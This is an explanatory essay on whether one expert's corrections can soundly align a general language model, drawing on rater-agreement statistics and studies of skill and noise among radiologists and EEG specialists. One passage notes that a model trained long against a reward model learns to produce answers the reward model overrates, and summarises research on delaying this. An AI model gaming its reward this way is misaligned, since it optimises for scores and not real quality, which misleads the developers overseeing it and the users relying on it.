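# Can one expert's corrections be a sound basis for aligning a general model?

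## What one expert's corrections are, and the argument for relying on them

A large language model is a program that predicts text. Developers first train it on a large body of writing, which makes it fluent and well informed but not yet very useful as an assistant. They then train it further on feedback from people who judge or improve its answers, using an algorithm that adjusts the model to produce more of what those people approved. The aim, which researchers call alignment, is a model that behaves as its developers and users intend. Large developers often hire many people to give this feedback, but in specialised fields it sometimes comes from a single expert, such as a physician or a lawyer, whose judgement the developers trust more than a crowd's.

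A correction is any feedback in which an expert changes, ranks, scores or criticises a model's output to improve the model. A general model is one that many people use for many kinds of task, unlike a model that a company builds for one product or customer. One expert may correct hundreds or thousands of a general model's answers, but a very large number of people will then receive answers on subjects the expert never looked at. Whether one expert's judgement is a sound basis for those answers depends partly on what a correction contains and how much of it the model retains after training.

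### Five ways to correct one answer

In an invented case, a 68-year-old who takes warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, asks a model whether ibuprofen is all right for a sore knee. The model drafts this answer: "Yes. Ibuprofen works well for knee pain. Take 400 mg up to three times a day with food, and see a doctor if the pain lasts more than two weeks." The draft is dangerous because taking ibuprofen with warfarin raises the risk of serious bleeding. A physician's correction could take any of five forms.

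| Form | What the physician does | What the developers still have to guess |
|---|---|---|
| Edit | Strikes out the "Yes" and the dose, writes "Avoid ibuprofen unless your warfarin clinic agrees, because the two together can cause serious bleeding", and keeps the advice about lasting pain | The reason for each change |
| Demonstration | Ignores the draft and writes a full answer: the bleeding risk, paracetamol as the usual alternative, a request to tell the clinic about regular use, and the signs of bleeding that need urgent care | Which differences from the draft mattered |
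| Ranking | Prefers a second draft, "Ask your pharmacist before you take anything new" | Whether the better draft is good enough |
| Score | Gives the draft 2 out of 10 | What was wrong with it |
| Written criticism | Writes: "This misses the interaction with warfarin. Anyone on a blood thinner should hear about bleeding before hearing about doses." | The exact wording of a good answer |

All five forms mix a fact about drugs, on which physicians would agree, with the physician's standard. The standard is the set of weights and cut-offs that an expert applies, such as how much worse a missed danger is than a needless warning. Another competent physician might accept every fact in the demonstration and still cut the list of bleeding signs, because they think long warnings frighten people out of treating their pain. A reader can't tell from a score of 2 how much of it came from the fact and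 how much from the standard. The written criticism comes closest to separating them, since its second sentence is a general rule that a reader could apply to other blood thinners and painkillers.

### How a correction changes a model

Edits and demonstrations suit supervised fine-tuning. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and those probabilities depend on billions of numerical weights. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights to make the expert's text a more probable reply to the corresponding question. Training maximizes the average of log π(*y* | *x*) over the expert's examples, where π(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the model π assigns to the expert's answer *y* given the question *x*. This method treats every word of the expert's text as a target, including words the expert left unchanged.

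Training on rankings or scores usually involves a reward model, a second model that takes a question and an answer and predicts the expert's verdict as a number. For rankings, the standard method is the Bradley–Terry formula, which gives the probability that the expert prefers answer B to answer A as 1 / (1 + e^−(r(B) − r(A))), where r is the reward. If B's reward exceeds A's by 2, the formula predicts that the expert will choose B about 88% of the time. Training adjusts r until such predictions fit the expert's choices. The main model then generates many answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning shifts the main model towards answers that score well. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains the main model directly on the ranked pairs.

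The reward model lets one person influence so much of a model's training, but it imitates the expert imperfectly, and a model trained against it for long enough learns to produce answers that it overrates. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, studied how to delay this. They trained one small model to write short stories and another to plan experiments in alignment research. At intervals, they updated the reward model using fresh assessments from an "expert", each a long written critique with a score. They measured success as a share of the improvement that training would produce if the expert could score every answer.

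On the story task, putting the expert's guidance into the reward model's instructions recovered up to 35% of that improvement with a fiftieth of the assessments. Fine-tuning the reward model on the full critiques recovered about 80% with as little as a twentieth of the assessments, and all of it with a third. The form of the correction made a large difference. When Ye and Benton trained the reward model on scores alone, the stories began to get worse within 200 training steps of every update. Training it on critiques alone worked as well as training it on both.

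That is decent evidence that an expert's reasons convey more information than an expert's marks. A major limitation is that the expert was a stronger language model, which never tires and always gives long explanations. A person would also struggle to provide that much feedback. Even the fine-tuning run that needed the least started with 3,000 assessments, which would take a physician 250 hours at five minutes each.

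One edit can supply training data for several of these methods. In *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) point out that the edited text is a demonstration and also ranks above the draft, while the amount of editing is a kind of score. They tested the first two signals with a simulated user who had hidden preferences about emails and summaries. In one version the user fixed everything that fell short, and in another only some of it. On summaries, fine-tuning on the thorough edits cut the editing that later drafts needed from 0.95 to 0.54, measured relative to the draft's length. Fine-tuning on the partial edits barely helped, at 0.93. Treating the partial edits as rankings did somewhat better (0.83), but with thorough edits the same method left the model worse than no training at all (1.08). A method combining the signals reached 0.21 and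 0.36 in the two versions. So if a busy expert repairs only the worst sentence, plain fine-tuning may treat the rest of the draft as approved.

Misra and colleagues also say that edits from one person, or one particular group, suit personalisation, where the goal is to learn what that person or group wants. For general preferences, they assume the edits come from an arbitrary set of people. A developer who trains a general model on one expert's edits is therefore trying to learn general preferences from data suited to personalisation.

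Either a person or a machine can revise an answer using written criticism. For the dataset *HelpSteer3* (2025), one set of annotators wrote free-text feedback on answers and a separate set rewrote the answers to match. An expert whose time is scarce could likewise write only the feedback and leave the rewriting to others. A developer can also put the criticism into the model's standing instructions as a rule, such as "If the user takes a blood thinner, explain the bleeding risk before giving any dose." This changes no weights, and anyone can read the rule or delete it. However, the expert has to be able to put the rule into words.

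### Reliability and validity

Whatever form the corrections take, they measure how good an answer is, so their reliability and validity matter. A measurement is reliable to the extent that repeating it gives the same result, whether the same physician grades the same answer a month later or a colleague grades it independently. It is valid to the extent that it measures what it is supposed to measure, which here might be whether patients who follow the answer come to less harm.

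A physician who failed every answer that lacked an emergency phone number would be perfectly reliable but not very valid. Low reliability, however, limits validity, because noise weakens a measurement's correlation with the truth. In classical test theory, that correlation cannot exceed the square root of the measurement's reliability, so a grader whose repeated grades correlate at 0.64 can correlate with the truth at 0.8 at most.

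When all the corrections come from one expert, the data contain no differences between people. The expert's own judgements of the same case still vary from one occasion to another, but researchers can observe this inconsistency only if the expert grades some cases twice.

### How to measure agreement

Percentage agreement is the share of cases on which two judges give the same verdict. It is easy to understand and it flatters judges who mostly say the same thing. Suppose two experts each grade 100 answers as pass or fail:

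| | Expert B passes | Expert B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A passes | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| Expert A fails | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

They agree on 70 + 10 = 80 cases. But each passes 80% of the cases, so two people giving random verdicts at those rates would both pass 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% and both fail 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, agreeing on 68 of the 100 by chance alone.

Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen published in 1960, takes this out. It is the observed agreement minus the chance agreement, divided by the most that anyone could have achieved beyond chance:

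κ = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.12 / 0.32 = 0.375

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Here 80% agreement gives such a modest kappa because, as the table shows, expert B passed half of the 20 answers that expert A failed. If each expert had passed only 50 answers, chance agreement would have been 50%, and the same 80 matching verdicts would have given a kappa of 0.6.

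Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two judges using unordered categories. Fleiss' kappa extends it to any fixed number of ratings per case, which need not come from the same people each time. It counts the pairs of ratings that agree. If four of five physicians pass an answer and one fails it, 6 of the 10 possible pairs agree, so that answer contributes 0.6. The formula averages these figures over all cases and corrects for the agreement expected by chance, which it estimates from the overall share of each verdict.

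Krippendorff's alpha is instead calculated from disagreement, as 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It can be used when some ratings are missing, and it can weight large disagreements more heavily than small ones, so that scores of 9 and 2 lower alpha more than scores of 9 and 8.

For numerical scores, researchers often use the intraclass correlation (ICC), which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the cases. If the variance from cases is 6, the variance from some experts being harsher than others is 2, and the leftover noise is 2, the ICC for absolute agreement is 6 / (6 + 2 + 2) = 0.6. A version for consistency ignores harshness and gives 6 / (6 + 2) = 0.75. A developer who only needs to know which of two answers is better can tolerate differences in harshness, but one who needs a cut-off for safe answers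 can't.

All these coefficients need at least two sets of judgements on the same cases, from two people or from one person on two occasions. They measure agreement rather than correctness. Two physicians who trained at the same hospital could agree on every answer while both following an outdated guideline.

### The case for a benevolent dictator

The best-known argument for relying on one expert comes from Hamel Husain and Shreya Shankar, who help companies test AI products and teach a course on "evals", the tests that show whether a product does what its makers want. Their *Frequently Asked Questions (And Answers) About AI Evals* (2025) advises most small and medium-sized companies to appoint a single domain expert as "benevolent dictator", such as a psychologist for a mental-health chatbot or a lawyer for a tool that analyses legal documents. This expert takes advice from colleagues but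 has the final word on quality.

The main reason given for relying on one expert is consistency. Willison (2024), in *Creating a LLM-as-a-Judge that drives business results*, a note on Husain's earlier guide, says one expert is better than many because the scores stay consistent. If one reviewer fails curt replies and another passes them, anyone building an automated judge from their verdicts has contradictory examples. Pooling the verdicts does not obviously help, since the result may be a standard that no competent person holds.

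An experienced professional has tacit knowledge and can recognise a bad answer before being able to say what rule it breaks. Husain and Shankar argue that no written rubric fully captures this knowledge, so they recommend having the expert review real outputs. Husain describes the method in *Using LLM-as-a-Judge For Evaluation*, a guide on his website, hamel.dev, that draws on work with more than 30 companies. The expert gives each output a pass or a fail and writes a critique detailed enough for a new employee to understand. The developer then puts the critiques into the instructions of a second language model, which acts as judge.

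At Honeycomb, a software company, the expert was Phillip Carter and the outputs were database queries. After three rounds of revision, the judge agreed with Carter more than 90% of the time. Husain warns that raw agreement misleads when nearly everything passes, but about half of these queries failed. If the judge also marked about half as failures, 90% agreement corresponds to a kappa of 0.8. Reading the judge's critiques also made Carter realise that he had been treating some edge cases inconsistently.

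Someone also has to take responsibility for deciding what the product should do when opinions differ. A named person can explain and revise the decision, while a committee can stall. Husain and Shankar suggest that a team that feels it needs five specialists to judge one interaction has probably given its product too broad a scope.

The scarcity of expert time is another reason to rely on one expert. Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues (2026), in *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation*, followed a university team for 12 weeks as it built a chatbot to advise lecturers on teaching. The teaching specialists supplied model conversations and helped write the grading criteria, but they grew tired of repetitive tasks, and the developers used artificially generated data when expert input ran short. If expert time is that hard to get, it makes sense to seek it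 from the best person available. Chrome for Developers' *Build an expert judge* similarly prefers 30 labels from a domain expert to 300 from non-experts, though this supports using experts in general and gives little reason to use only one.

The strongest form of the argument is that a product needs a definite standard, and one capable person can hold a subtler standard than any document, apply it more evenly than a group, and answer for it afterwards. This is persuasive for a product team, and it matches how newspapers and restaurants have long managed quality. However, the evidence for it is consulting and teaching experience, not a comparison of teams with one expert and teams with several. Husain and Shankar call their answers "sharp opinions", not universal truths.

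They also limit the advice to evaluating one product for known users. They accept that larger organisations, or those that work across several domains or cultures, may need several annotators, who should label the same cases independently and measure their agreement with a statistic such as Cohen's kappa. The current edition, hamel.dev's *AI Evals*, adds that for a language the team does not speak, a reviewer who knows both the language and the culture should set the standard. One situation where Husain has seen his method fail is a product that promises to do anything the user wants, and a general model comes close to fitting that description. The two offer this warning about breadth as a reason to narrow the product, but for a general model it is a reason to doubt that the advice transfers.

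An expert's verdict is also easier to check in testing than in training. A product team that doubts its expert's verdict on a test can look at the output and overrule it. Once the verdict has shaped a general model's weights, the people who receive the model's answers can't inspect the verdict or the output it was based on.

### Aroyo and Welty's objection

A decade before the benevolent dictator proposal, Aroyo and Welty (2015) criticised the habit of trusting one judgement per case. *Truth Is a Lie* lists seven myths about human annotation, the labelling of data for machines to learn from. The fourth is "One Is Enough" and the fifth is "Experts Are Better". Both rest on the first myth, that every example has one correct interpretation.

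Aroyo and Welty's evidence came from medical sentences. Annotators read a sentence with two highlighted terms and chose the relation it expressed between them, such as "causes", "treats" or "side effect". One sentence reported that patients with kidney failure who received gadolinium agents, which are used in scans, showed signs of a particular disease. Some annotators chose "causes" and others "side effect", and both readings are reasonable. Some sentences had five or six popular interpretations, and the distribution of answers stabilized only with about 15 annotators per sentence. Aroyo and Welty concluded that disagreement reveals which sentences are vague and which categories overlap, and that this information is lost when each sentence has only one annotation.

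They were equally unimpressed by medical experts, whose accuracy averaged 0.79 over 12 relations, against the crowd's 0.81. But the experts did better on seven of the 12, and their overall deficit comes from one vague category, "associated with", where they scored 0.31 and the crowd 0.87. Without that category, the experts lead by 0.84 to 0.80.

The experts' typical mistake was to mark a relation that they knew to be true but the sentence did not state. For example, when a sentence mentioned haemophilia and the joint disease it brings on, they marked "causes". That is an error in a test of literal reading, but the patient on warfarin consults a physician for knowledge that goes beyond the text.

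When Aroyo and Welty objected to relying on a single annotator, they were criticising projects that divide a large dataset among many annotators, so that often more than 90% of the examples get only one person's view. The resulting labels mix several people's standards, and nobody knows which standard was applied where. One expert who labels everything avoids that mixture. But their deeper objection still applies, because one person's labels cannot show which cases competent judges would disagree on.

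Aroyo and Welty also found that ever more precise guidelines remove disagreement but do not improve quality, because they push annotators into choices they may not believe in. This counts against the usual advice to refine the rubric until agreement is consistently high, which Husain and Shankar give to teams with several annotators. If a team reaches a high kappa this way, the score is partly an artefact of the rubric.

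Kapania, Posada and colleagues (2026) reviewed annotation research from 2020 to 2025 and found that their complaint still applies. They describe a "consensus trap" in which developers treat human disagreement as technical noise. The open question in Google Research's *Building better AI benchmarks* is how to divide a fixed budget between rating more items and collecting more ratings of each.

Ibuprofen raises the bleeding risk of someone on warfarin however people vote on it, so Aroyo and Welty go too far when they say that truth outside mathematics is "entirely relative". Their argument is more persuasive for the part of a correction that expresses a standard, such as how long the warning should be, how firmly the model should refuse, or when it should send someone to hospital. A product team can appoint someone to set these standards, but for a general model, that choice of person needs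 a justification that the people affected could accept.

### Four premises

The case for aligning a general model on one expert's corrections is sound only if four separate claims are all true.

1. The expert is right about the corrected cases. This concerns skill, meaning how accurately the expert tells better answers from worse ones when someone checks them against the truth or a later outcome. A good reputation and a steady hand are not enough, since a physician can be consistently wrong about a drug.

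2. A model can recover the expert's standard from the corrections. The physician may know exactly why the ibuprofen answer was bad and still supply only a 2 out of 10, from which a reward model could just as well learn that short answers are bad. An expert whose criteria shift during the grading makes the task harder.

3. The standard holds for other people. A threshold for warnings that suits one physician's patients may be wrong for patients elsewhere, or may be one that other competent physicians reject. Product teams largely escape this problem by choosing an expert who knows their users. The users of a general model have no single such representative.

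4. The standard carries over to tasks that the expert never corrected. After training on the warfarin answer and others like it, a model might explain the main danger first for every drug, which the physician would welcome. It might do so only for warfarin. Or it might start opening recipes with a paragraph on allergies.

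## Skill, personal standards and inconsistency in one expert's judgment

A physician who fails a model's answer about a painkiller may have spotted a real danger. The physician may also be stricter than most colleagues, or tired enough to fail an answer they would pass tomorrow. The first premise is about skill alone, but a single verdict also reflects the expert's personal standard and inconsistency, and nobody can separate the three from that verdict alone.

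### Level, pattern and occasion noise

In their book *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein define noise as unwanted variation between judgements that ought to be identical, and bias as error that leans the same way on average. Level noise is variation in judges' average ratings, as when one physician grades everything more harshly than another. Pattern noise is variation in how individual judges react to particular cases, beyond their usual harshness. Some pattern noise is stable, and the rest is occasion noise, which comes from passing influences such as fatigue, hunger or time pressure. *Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making* (Dlugos, Mazwi and colleagues, 2025) uses these categories to sort 14 medical studies.

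Suppose that physicians would on average give the ibuprofen answer 6 out of 10. One physician marks everything a point lower than colleagues do, takes off two more points whenever a blood thinner is involved, and takes off another at the end of a long clinic. The score is 6 − 1 − 2 − 1 = 2. If these influences are independent of one another, their variances add up across many physicians and cases:

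noise variance = level variance + stable pattern variance + occasion variance

Occasion noise is another name for inconsistency. Level noise often reflects a difference in personal standards, since a physician who dreads missed dangers will fail more answers of every kind, but differences in skill can also produce it. Stable pattern noise is harder to classify. Dlugos and colleagues describe a doctor who once missed an important diagnosis in a farmer and now sends every farmer with chest pain for an angiogram, an X-ray of the heart's arteries. If the habit doesn't make the doctor more accurate, it is an idiosyncrasy. But a toxicologist who marks down answers about blood thinners may know something that colleagues don't, and someone looking only at a table of scores couldn't distinguish that knowledge from an idiosyncrasy.

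This scheme has no separate component for skill, because researchers can measure noise without knowing any right answers. A mistake that every expert makes does not add to the noise.

Nascimento, McLaren and colleagues (2026), in *Noise in the diagnosis of epilepsy by experts*, measured all three kinds of noise. Twenty epilepsy specialists read 50 case histories and judged whether each patient had epilepsy, then judged the same cases again at least 30 days later. Video monitoring or long follow-up had already established the true diagnoses. Differences between the patients accounted for about two-thirds of the variation in verdicts, and noise for the other third. When the specialists had no test results, level noise was the largest source, at 23% of the variation. When they had brain-wave recordings and scans, pattern noise was the largest, at 24%, apparently because the extra evidence gave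 them more to interpret in their own ways.

Occasion noise contributed only 1%, but a specialist had a 16% chance of reversing their own diagnosis, compared with a 26% chance that two different specialists would disagree. A small change of mind can flip a case that lies close to the cut-off, so the reversals matter more than the 1% to someone collecting yes-or-no corrections. Sixteen of the 26 percentage points of disagreement between two specialists would appear even if the same person read the case twice, and stable differences between people add only the other 10.

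How often experts contradict themselves depends on the task. Yuan, Katyal and colleagues (2025), in *Intra-rater Reliability in EEG Interpretation by Experts*, gave 13 specialists the same 100 brain-wave recordings twice, at least 60 days apart, without telling them. The specialists agreed with themselves 96% of the time on a type of epileptic abnormality that affects both sides of the brain, but 82% of the time on whether a recording contained any non-epileptic abnormality. Raw agreement overstates consistency here too, because some of it occurs by chance. Self-agreement was 90% on focal epileptic abnormalities, which only 20 of the 100 recordings contained. If a reader marked about a fifth of the recordings each time, chance alone would give 68% agreement, and the 90% corresponds to a kappa of about 0.69. Surgeons were less consistent in an older study that Dlugos and colleagues review,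 changing at least a fifth of their opinions between one occasion and the next on 12 of 19 test cases.

Inconsistency is the easiest of the three problems to address, because an expert can grade the same case again and a model of the expert can average out some of the variation. Neither step shows whether the expert's usual verdict is right.

### Radiologists who diagnosed more pneumonia and missed more

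Separating skill from personal standards takes many experts, comparable cases and some later evidence of who was right. Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2019), in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, found all three in the emergency departments of the US Veterans Health Administration. They started with 5.5 million chest X-rays from 1999 to 2015 and dropped repeat X-rays, incomplete records and radiologists with very few cases. This left about 4.7 million X-rays, read by 3,199 radiologists.

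An X-ray usually goes to whichever radiologist is on call, so within one location and time slot the assignment is close to random, and each radiologist should see a similar mix of patients. The researchers checked this with 77 characteristics of the patients and their X-ray orders. These strongly predicted whether a patient would receive a pneumonia diagnosis but only weakly predicted which kind of radiologist the patient got. The small remaining imbalance does not seem to drive the results, because the main finding was slightly stronger in the 44 locations where the ages of patients were evenly spread across radiologists.

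Chan and colleagues counted a miss when a patient left without a pneumonia diagnosis and received one within the next 10 days. Radiologists differed a good deal in both their diagnosis rates and their miss rates. Moving a patient from a radiologist at the 10th percentile of diagnosis rates to one at the 90th would raise the chance of a diagnosis from 8.9% to 12.3%. Moving a patient between the same percentiles of miss rates would raise the chance of a miss from 0.2% to 1.8%.

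The radiologists who diagnosed pneumonia more often also sent more people home with the disease undiagnosed. A hundred extra diagnoses went with about 29 extra misses. If the radiologists were equally skilled and differed only in caution, a hundred extra diagnoses would instead have reduced misses by somewhere between zero and a hundred.

Differences in skill can explain that pattern, but caution can't. A radiologist who has trouble telling who is ill, and who fears missing pneumonia, will sensibly diagnose more people and still miss more of the sick ones. According to *The role of diagnostic skill*, the researchers' plain-language account in Microeconomic Insights, a radiologist who both diagnoses more and misses more than another with similar patients is the less skilled of the two.

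To measure skill, Chan and colleagues modelled each patient as having an underlying degree of illness, of which the radiologist receives a noisy signal. Skill is the correlation between that signal and the patient's true state. It averaged 0.85, ranging from 0.76 at the 10th percentile of radiologists to 0.93 at the 90th. A radiologist's standard is the weight they give a miss relative to a false alarm. On average, radiologists behaved as if a miss were 6.71 times as bad as a false alarm, ranging from 5.60 at the 10th percentile to 7.91 at the 90th.

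The researchers then simulated giving every radiologist average skill while letting each keep their own standard. This cut the variation in diagnosis rates by 39% and in miss rates by 78%. Giving everyone the same standard instead cut the variation in diagnosis rates by 29% and did not significantly change the variation in miss rates. Standards therefore explain a fair share of why radiologists decide differently, but how many sick patients they miss depends mostly on skill.

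The researchers could not observe false alarms, because once a patient has taken antibiotics it is often impossible to tell whether there was any pneumonia. The figures for skill and standards therefore rely on assumptions about the shape of the signal. The finding that radiologists who diagnosed more cases also missed more is firmer, because it assumes only that their patients were comparable. Skill in this study also includes effort and how clearly a radiologist reports to the treating physician.

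Preferences, as the researchers use the term, can include mistakes. A radiologist who misjudges their own accuracy will choose the wrong cut-off, and in the data this will look like unusual values. Similarly, a physician who fails an unusually large number of a model's answers might defend this as a considered view about risk when it comes from misplaced confidence in their ability to spot danger.

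### What a different cut-off changes

Let *p* be the probability that a patient has pneumonia, and let a false alarm cost 1 and a miss cost *β*. Diagnosing the patient has an expected cost of 1 − *p*, the chance that the diagnosis is a false alarm. Sending the patient home has an expected cost of *βp*. Diagnosis is the better choice when *βp* is greater than 1 − *p*, which means when

*p* > 1 / (1 + *β*)

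The average ratio of 6.71 gives a cut-off of 1/7.71, or about 13%. A ratio of 5.60 gives about 15%, and 7.91 gives about 11%. So if two radiologists both put a patient's chance of pneumonia at 12%, the one with the highest of these ratios would give antibiotics and the one with the average ratio would not.

The model also gives the point on the radiologist's own signal where this cut-off falls. If *α* is skill and *ν* is the degree of illness above which a patient has pneumonia, the best cut-off on the signal is

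*τ* = [*ν* − √(1 − *α*²) Φ⁻¹(*β* / (1 + *β*))] / *α*

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard normal curve. Two radiologists with identical values but different skill should therefore draw the line at different points. The table applies the formula to 1,000 patients at risk, of whom 51 have pneumonia, the rate that Chan and colleagues estimated.

| Radiologist | Skill | Cost of a miss relative to a false alarm | Diagnosed | Missed | False alarms |
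|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average skill, less worried about misses | 0.85 | 5.60 | 99 | 12 | 60 |
| Average skill, more worried about misses | 0.85 | 7.91 | 121 | 9 | 79 |
| High skill, average standard | 0.93 | 6.71 | 95 | 5 | 49 |
| Low skill, average standard | 0.76 | 6.71 | 118 | 15 | 82 |

Of the two radiologists of average skill, the more worried one has three fewer misses but 19 more false alarms. Both rank patients equally well, so someone who dislikes that trade-off can change it afterwards by moving the cut-off.

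The low-skill radiologist misses more patients and raises more false alarms than the high-skill one, even though they have the same values. Moving the cut-off can reduce one kind of error only by increasing the other, because it changes how far down the ranking the radiologist diagnoses without correcting a ranking that puts some healthy people above sick ones. To miss as few patients as the high-skill radiologist, the low-skill one would have to diagnose about 250 of the 1,000 people, and about 200 of those diagnoses would be false alarms.

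An expert's verdicts can also mislead anyone trying to infer their standard. In the table, the low-skill radiologist diagnoses 118 patients and the worried one 121. A developer who saw only those totals would probably call both cautious, and would be wrong about the low-skill one. In the simulations of Chan and colleagues, requiring everyone to use the same cut-off on the signal made outcomes worse overall, because it stopped less skilled radiologists from compensating for what they couldn't see.

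This favours asking an expert who corrects a model for a more detailed judgment than pass or fail. If a physician says that an answer has a 10% chance of causing serious harm, the developer can later decide that 10% is acceptable for one use and not for another. A fail, which Husain's method collects along with a critique, already depends on the physician's own cut-off for acceptable risk. The developer can learn that cut-off from the critique only if the physician mentions it. Probabilities don't fully solve the problem, because harms that a physician rates at 10% may actually occur 3% or 30% of the time, and checking this requires data on outcomes.

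### Do EEG readers differ in accuracy or in cut-off?

If competent experts rank cases alike and differ only in where they set the cut-off, relying on one of them is much less risky, because any of them could supply the ranking and someone else could choose the cut-off. The best evidence for this comes from electroencephalography (EEG), the recording of the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Specialists search these recordings for brief, sharp waves that occur between seizures and help diagnose epilepsy. Ordinary brain activity and muscle movements can produce waves that look very similar.

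In *Interrater Reliability of Experts in Identifying Interictal Epileptiform Discharges in Electroencephalograms* (2020), Jing, Herlopian and colleagues had eight experts label 13,262 candidate waves as epileptic or not. Pairs of experts agreed on 72% of the waves on average, with a chance-corrected agreement of 0.49, and the pair that agreed least did so on only 38%. Yet the experts tended to agree on which recordings had many epileptic waves and which had few. The number of waves they marked as epileptic in each recording had an average correlation of 0.96 between pairs of experts.

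The researchers then tested whether one formula could reproduce every expert's verdicts. They measured 23 features of each wave, such as its height and the steepness of its sides, and fitted a single statistical model that turned these into a probability. Each expert got a personal cut-off on that probability, ranging from 0.24 for the most lenient to 0.82 for the strictest. With these cut-offs, the shared model matched a median of 80% of an expert's verdicts. Fitting a separate model to each expert, which would have allowed for experts weighting height and steepness differently, gave the same accuracy to two decimal places.

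The shared model still got about a fifth of the verdicts wrong. Some of these errors may come from inconsistency in the experts' judgments. Others may reflect skill that the model could not capture, since the experts saw ten seconds of recording from every electrode and the model had only measurements of the wave.

Jing, Ge and colleagues (2023) reached a similar conclusion about other EEG patterns, including seizures, in a larger study, *Interrater Reliability of Expert Electroencephalographers Identifying Seizures and Rhythmic and Periodic Patterns*. They collected labels from 30 experts at 18 institutions, and pairs of experts agreed on only 52% of the ten-second segments. The researchers plotted each expert's rate of true detections against their rate of false alarms. Experts who are equally accurate and differ only in cut-off should lie on a single receiver operating characteristic (ROC)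 curve. One such curve accounted for about 95% of the variation, so the researchers concluded that the experts differed mostly in cut-off rather than in expertise.

Accuracy does vary with training. In *Measuring expertise in identifying interictal epileptiform discharges*, Harid, Jing and colleagues (2022) built an online test from the 13,262 waves and estimated each reader's skill and cut-off separately. They measured skill as the area under the reader's ROC curve, which is the chance that the reader would rate a randomly chosen epileptic wave above a randomly chosen lookalike. Guessing gives 0.5. Novices had a median of 0.735, experienced readers without specialist training 0.852, and experts 0.891. The experienced non-experts caught slightly more of the epileptic waves than the experts did (81% against 80%), but they raised many more false alarms (27% against 18%). Measuring a reader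 this precisely took 549 waves, far more than most developers would think to use when screening their expert.

One possible reason the radiologists differed so much in skill and the EEG experts so little is that the EEG experts were a more uniform group. All had specialist training in a narrow task, and all but two of those in the 2020 study had trained at the same institution. The radiologists worked across a national health system, and some rarely read chest X-rays.

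The more worrying reason is that the two lines of research judged accuracy by different standards. Chan and colleagues checked radiologists against what later happened to patients. The EEG studies checked experts against the consensus of the same or similar experts. A reader who was more accurate than the group would have scored lower for disagreeing with it, and an error that they all shared would have counted as correct. The EEG studies are good evidence that trained readers rank waves alike but weaker evidence that they are equally skilled, and they can't show how skilled the readers are as a group.

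### When experience produces skill

Few developers will have outcomes for thousands of their expert's past judgements, so they will often have to infer skill from the kind of work the expert has done. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Kahneman and Gary Klein, a psychologist known for studying firefighters' fast decisions, tried to work out when such an inference is safe. They largely agreed, although Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting the errors of intuition and Klein its successes.

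They set two conditions for reliable intuition. The environment has to be regular, so that the cues an expert can observe have a stable relationship with what happens next, and the expert needs long practice in it with prompt, clear feedback. Chess and firefighting meet both conditions well. Long-range political forecasting isn't regular enough, so even decades of experience should not produce reliable intuitions about it.

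Misleading feedback can be worse than none. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century physician who seemed to have a gift for predicting which patients would develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues, but he spread the disease because he did not wash his hands between patients. Many of his predictions therefore came true, which would have given him every reason to feel confident.

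Kahneman and Klein therefore consider confidence a poor guide to skill, and it is not always a good guide to consistency either. In the study by Yuan and colleagues, the specialists who felt surest of their ability to recognise focal epileptic abnormalities agreed with themselves less often when judging them. With 13 specialists this is only weak evidence, but it counts against the natural tendency to pick the expert who sounds most certain.

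In *Competence in Experts* (1992), the psychologist James Shanteau examined how experts' performance depends on their tasks. He compared professions whose experts tend to perform well, such as weather forecasters, livestock judges and chess masters, with those whose experts tend to perform badly, such as clinical psychologists, personnel selectors and stockbrokers. The successful professions mostly judge things rather than human behaviour. Their experts face recurring problems, can break them into parts, and find out how their judgements turned out. Physicians appeared on both sides because their work includes tasks of both kinds.

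The ibuprofen correction also contains both kinds. Whether ibuprofen is dangerous with warfarin depends on a stable chemical and biological relationship, which a physician can look up as well as remember. The physician also has to predict whether a frightened 68-year-old will follow a long list of warnings or give up on pain relief altogether, and a physician who rarely hears what patients did after they got home has had little chance to learn this. People can easily mistake the physician's authority on the drug interaction for authority on the wording.

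Correcting a model's answers is a poor way to learn, because a physician can correct 2,000 drafts without getting feedback on what happened to any of the readers. The 2,000th correction may be faster and more consistent than the first without being more accurate. The radiologists' results are a little more encouraging about experience in ordinary work. Older radiologists, and those for whom chest X-rays made up more of their workload, were more skilled on average, while the rank of their medical school made little difference. This doesn't prove that practice made them better, since departments may have given more chest X-rays to radiologists who were already good at them. The more skilled radiologists also spent longer on each report and wrote shorter ones.

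### An index that needs no right answers

Many professional judgements have no outcome that anyone can check. Nobody can look up the correct grade for an essay. In 2003, David Weiss and Shanteau proposed a way to assess experts in such fields from their judgements alone. They reasoned that a good judge must discriminate, which means responding differently to different cases, and must be consistent, which means responding similarly when the same case comes up again. Their index divides discrimination by inconsistency:

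index = (variance between cases) / (variance between repeated judgements of the same case)

Each variance is a mean square, as in an analysis of variance. Suppose a physician grades three answers twice each. A dangerous answer gets 2 and 3, a mediocre one gets 5 and 6, and a good one gets 8 and 9. The mean square between the answers is 18 and the mean square within them is 0.5, so the index, which is their ratio, is 36. Using the ratio guards against rewarding a physician who is perfectly consistent only because every answer gets a 5, or one who gives marks at random and discriminates between answers only by accident.

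A judge who reliably responds to an irrelevant feature can score as well on the index as one who responds to the right feature. For example, a second physician might give 8 and 9 to the dangerous answer, 5 and 6 to the mediocre one, and 2 and 3 to the good one, perhaps because this physician rewards brevity and the dangerous answer was the shortest. The mean squares are the same, so the index is again 36, although the ranking is backwards. Weiss and Shanteau recognised this weakness and regarded a high score as necessary for expertise but not sufficient.

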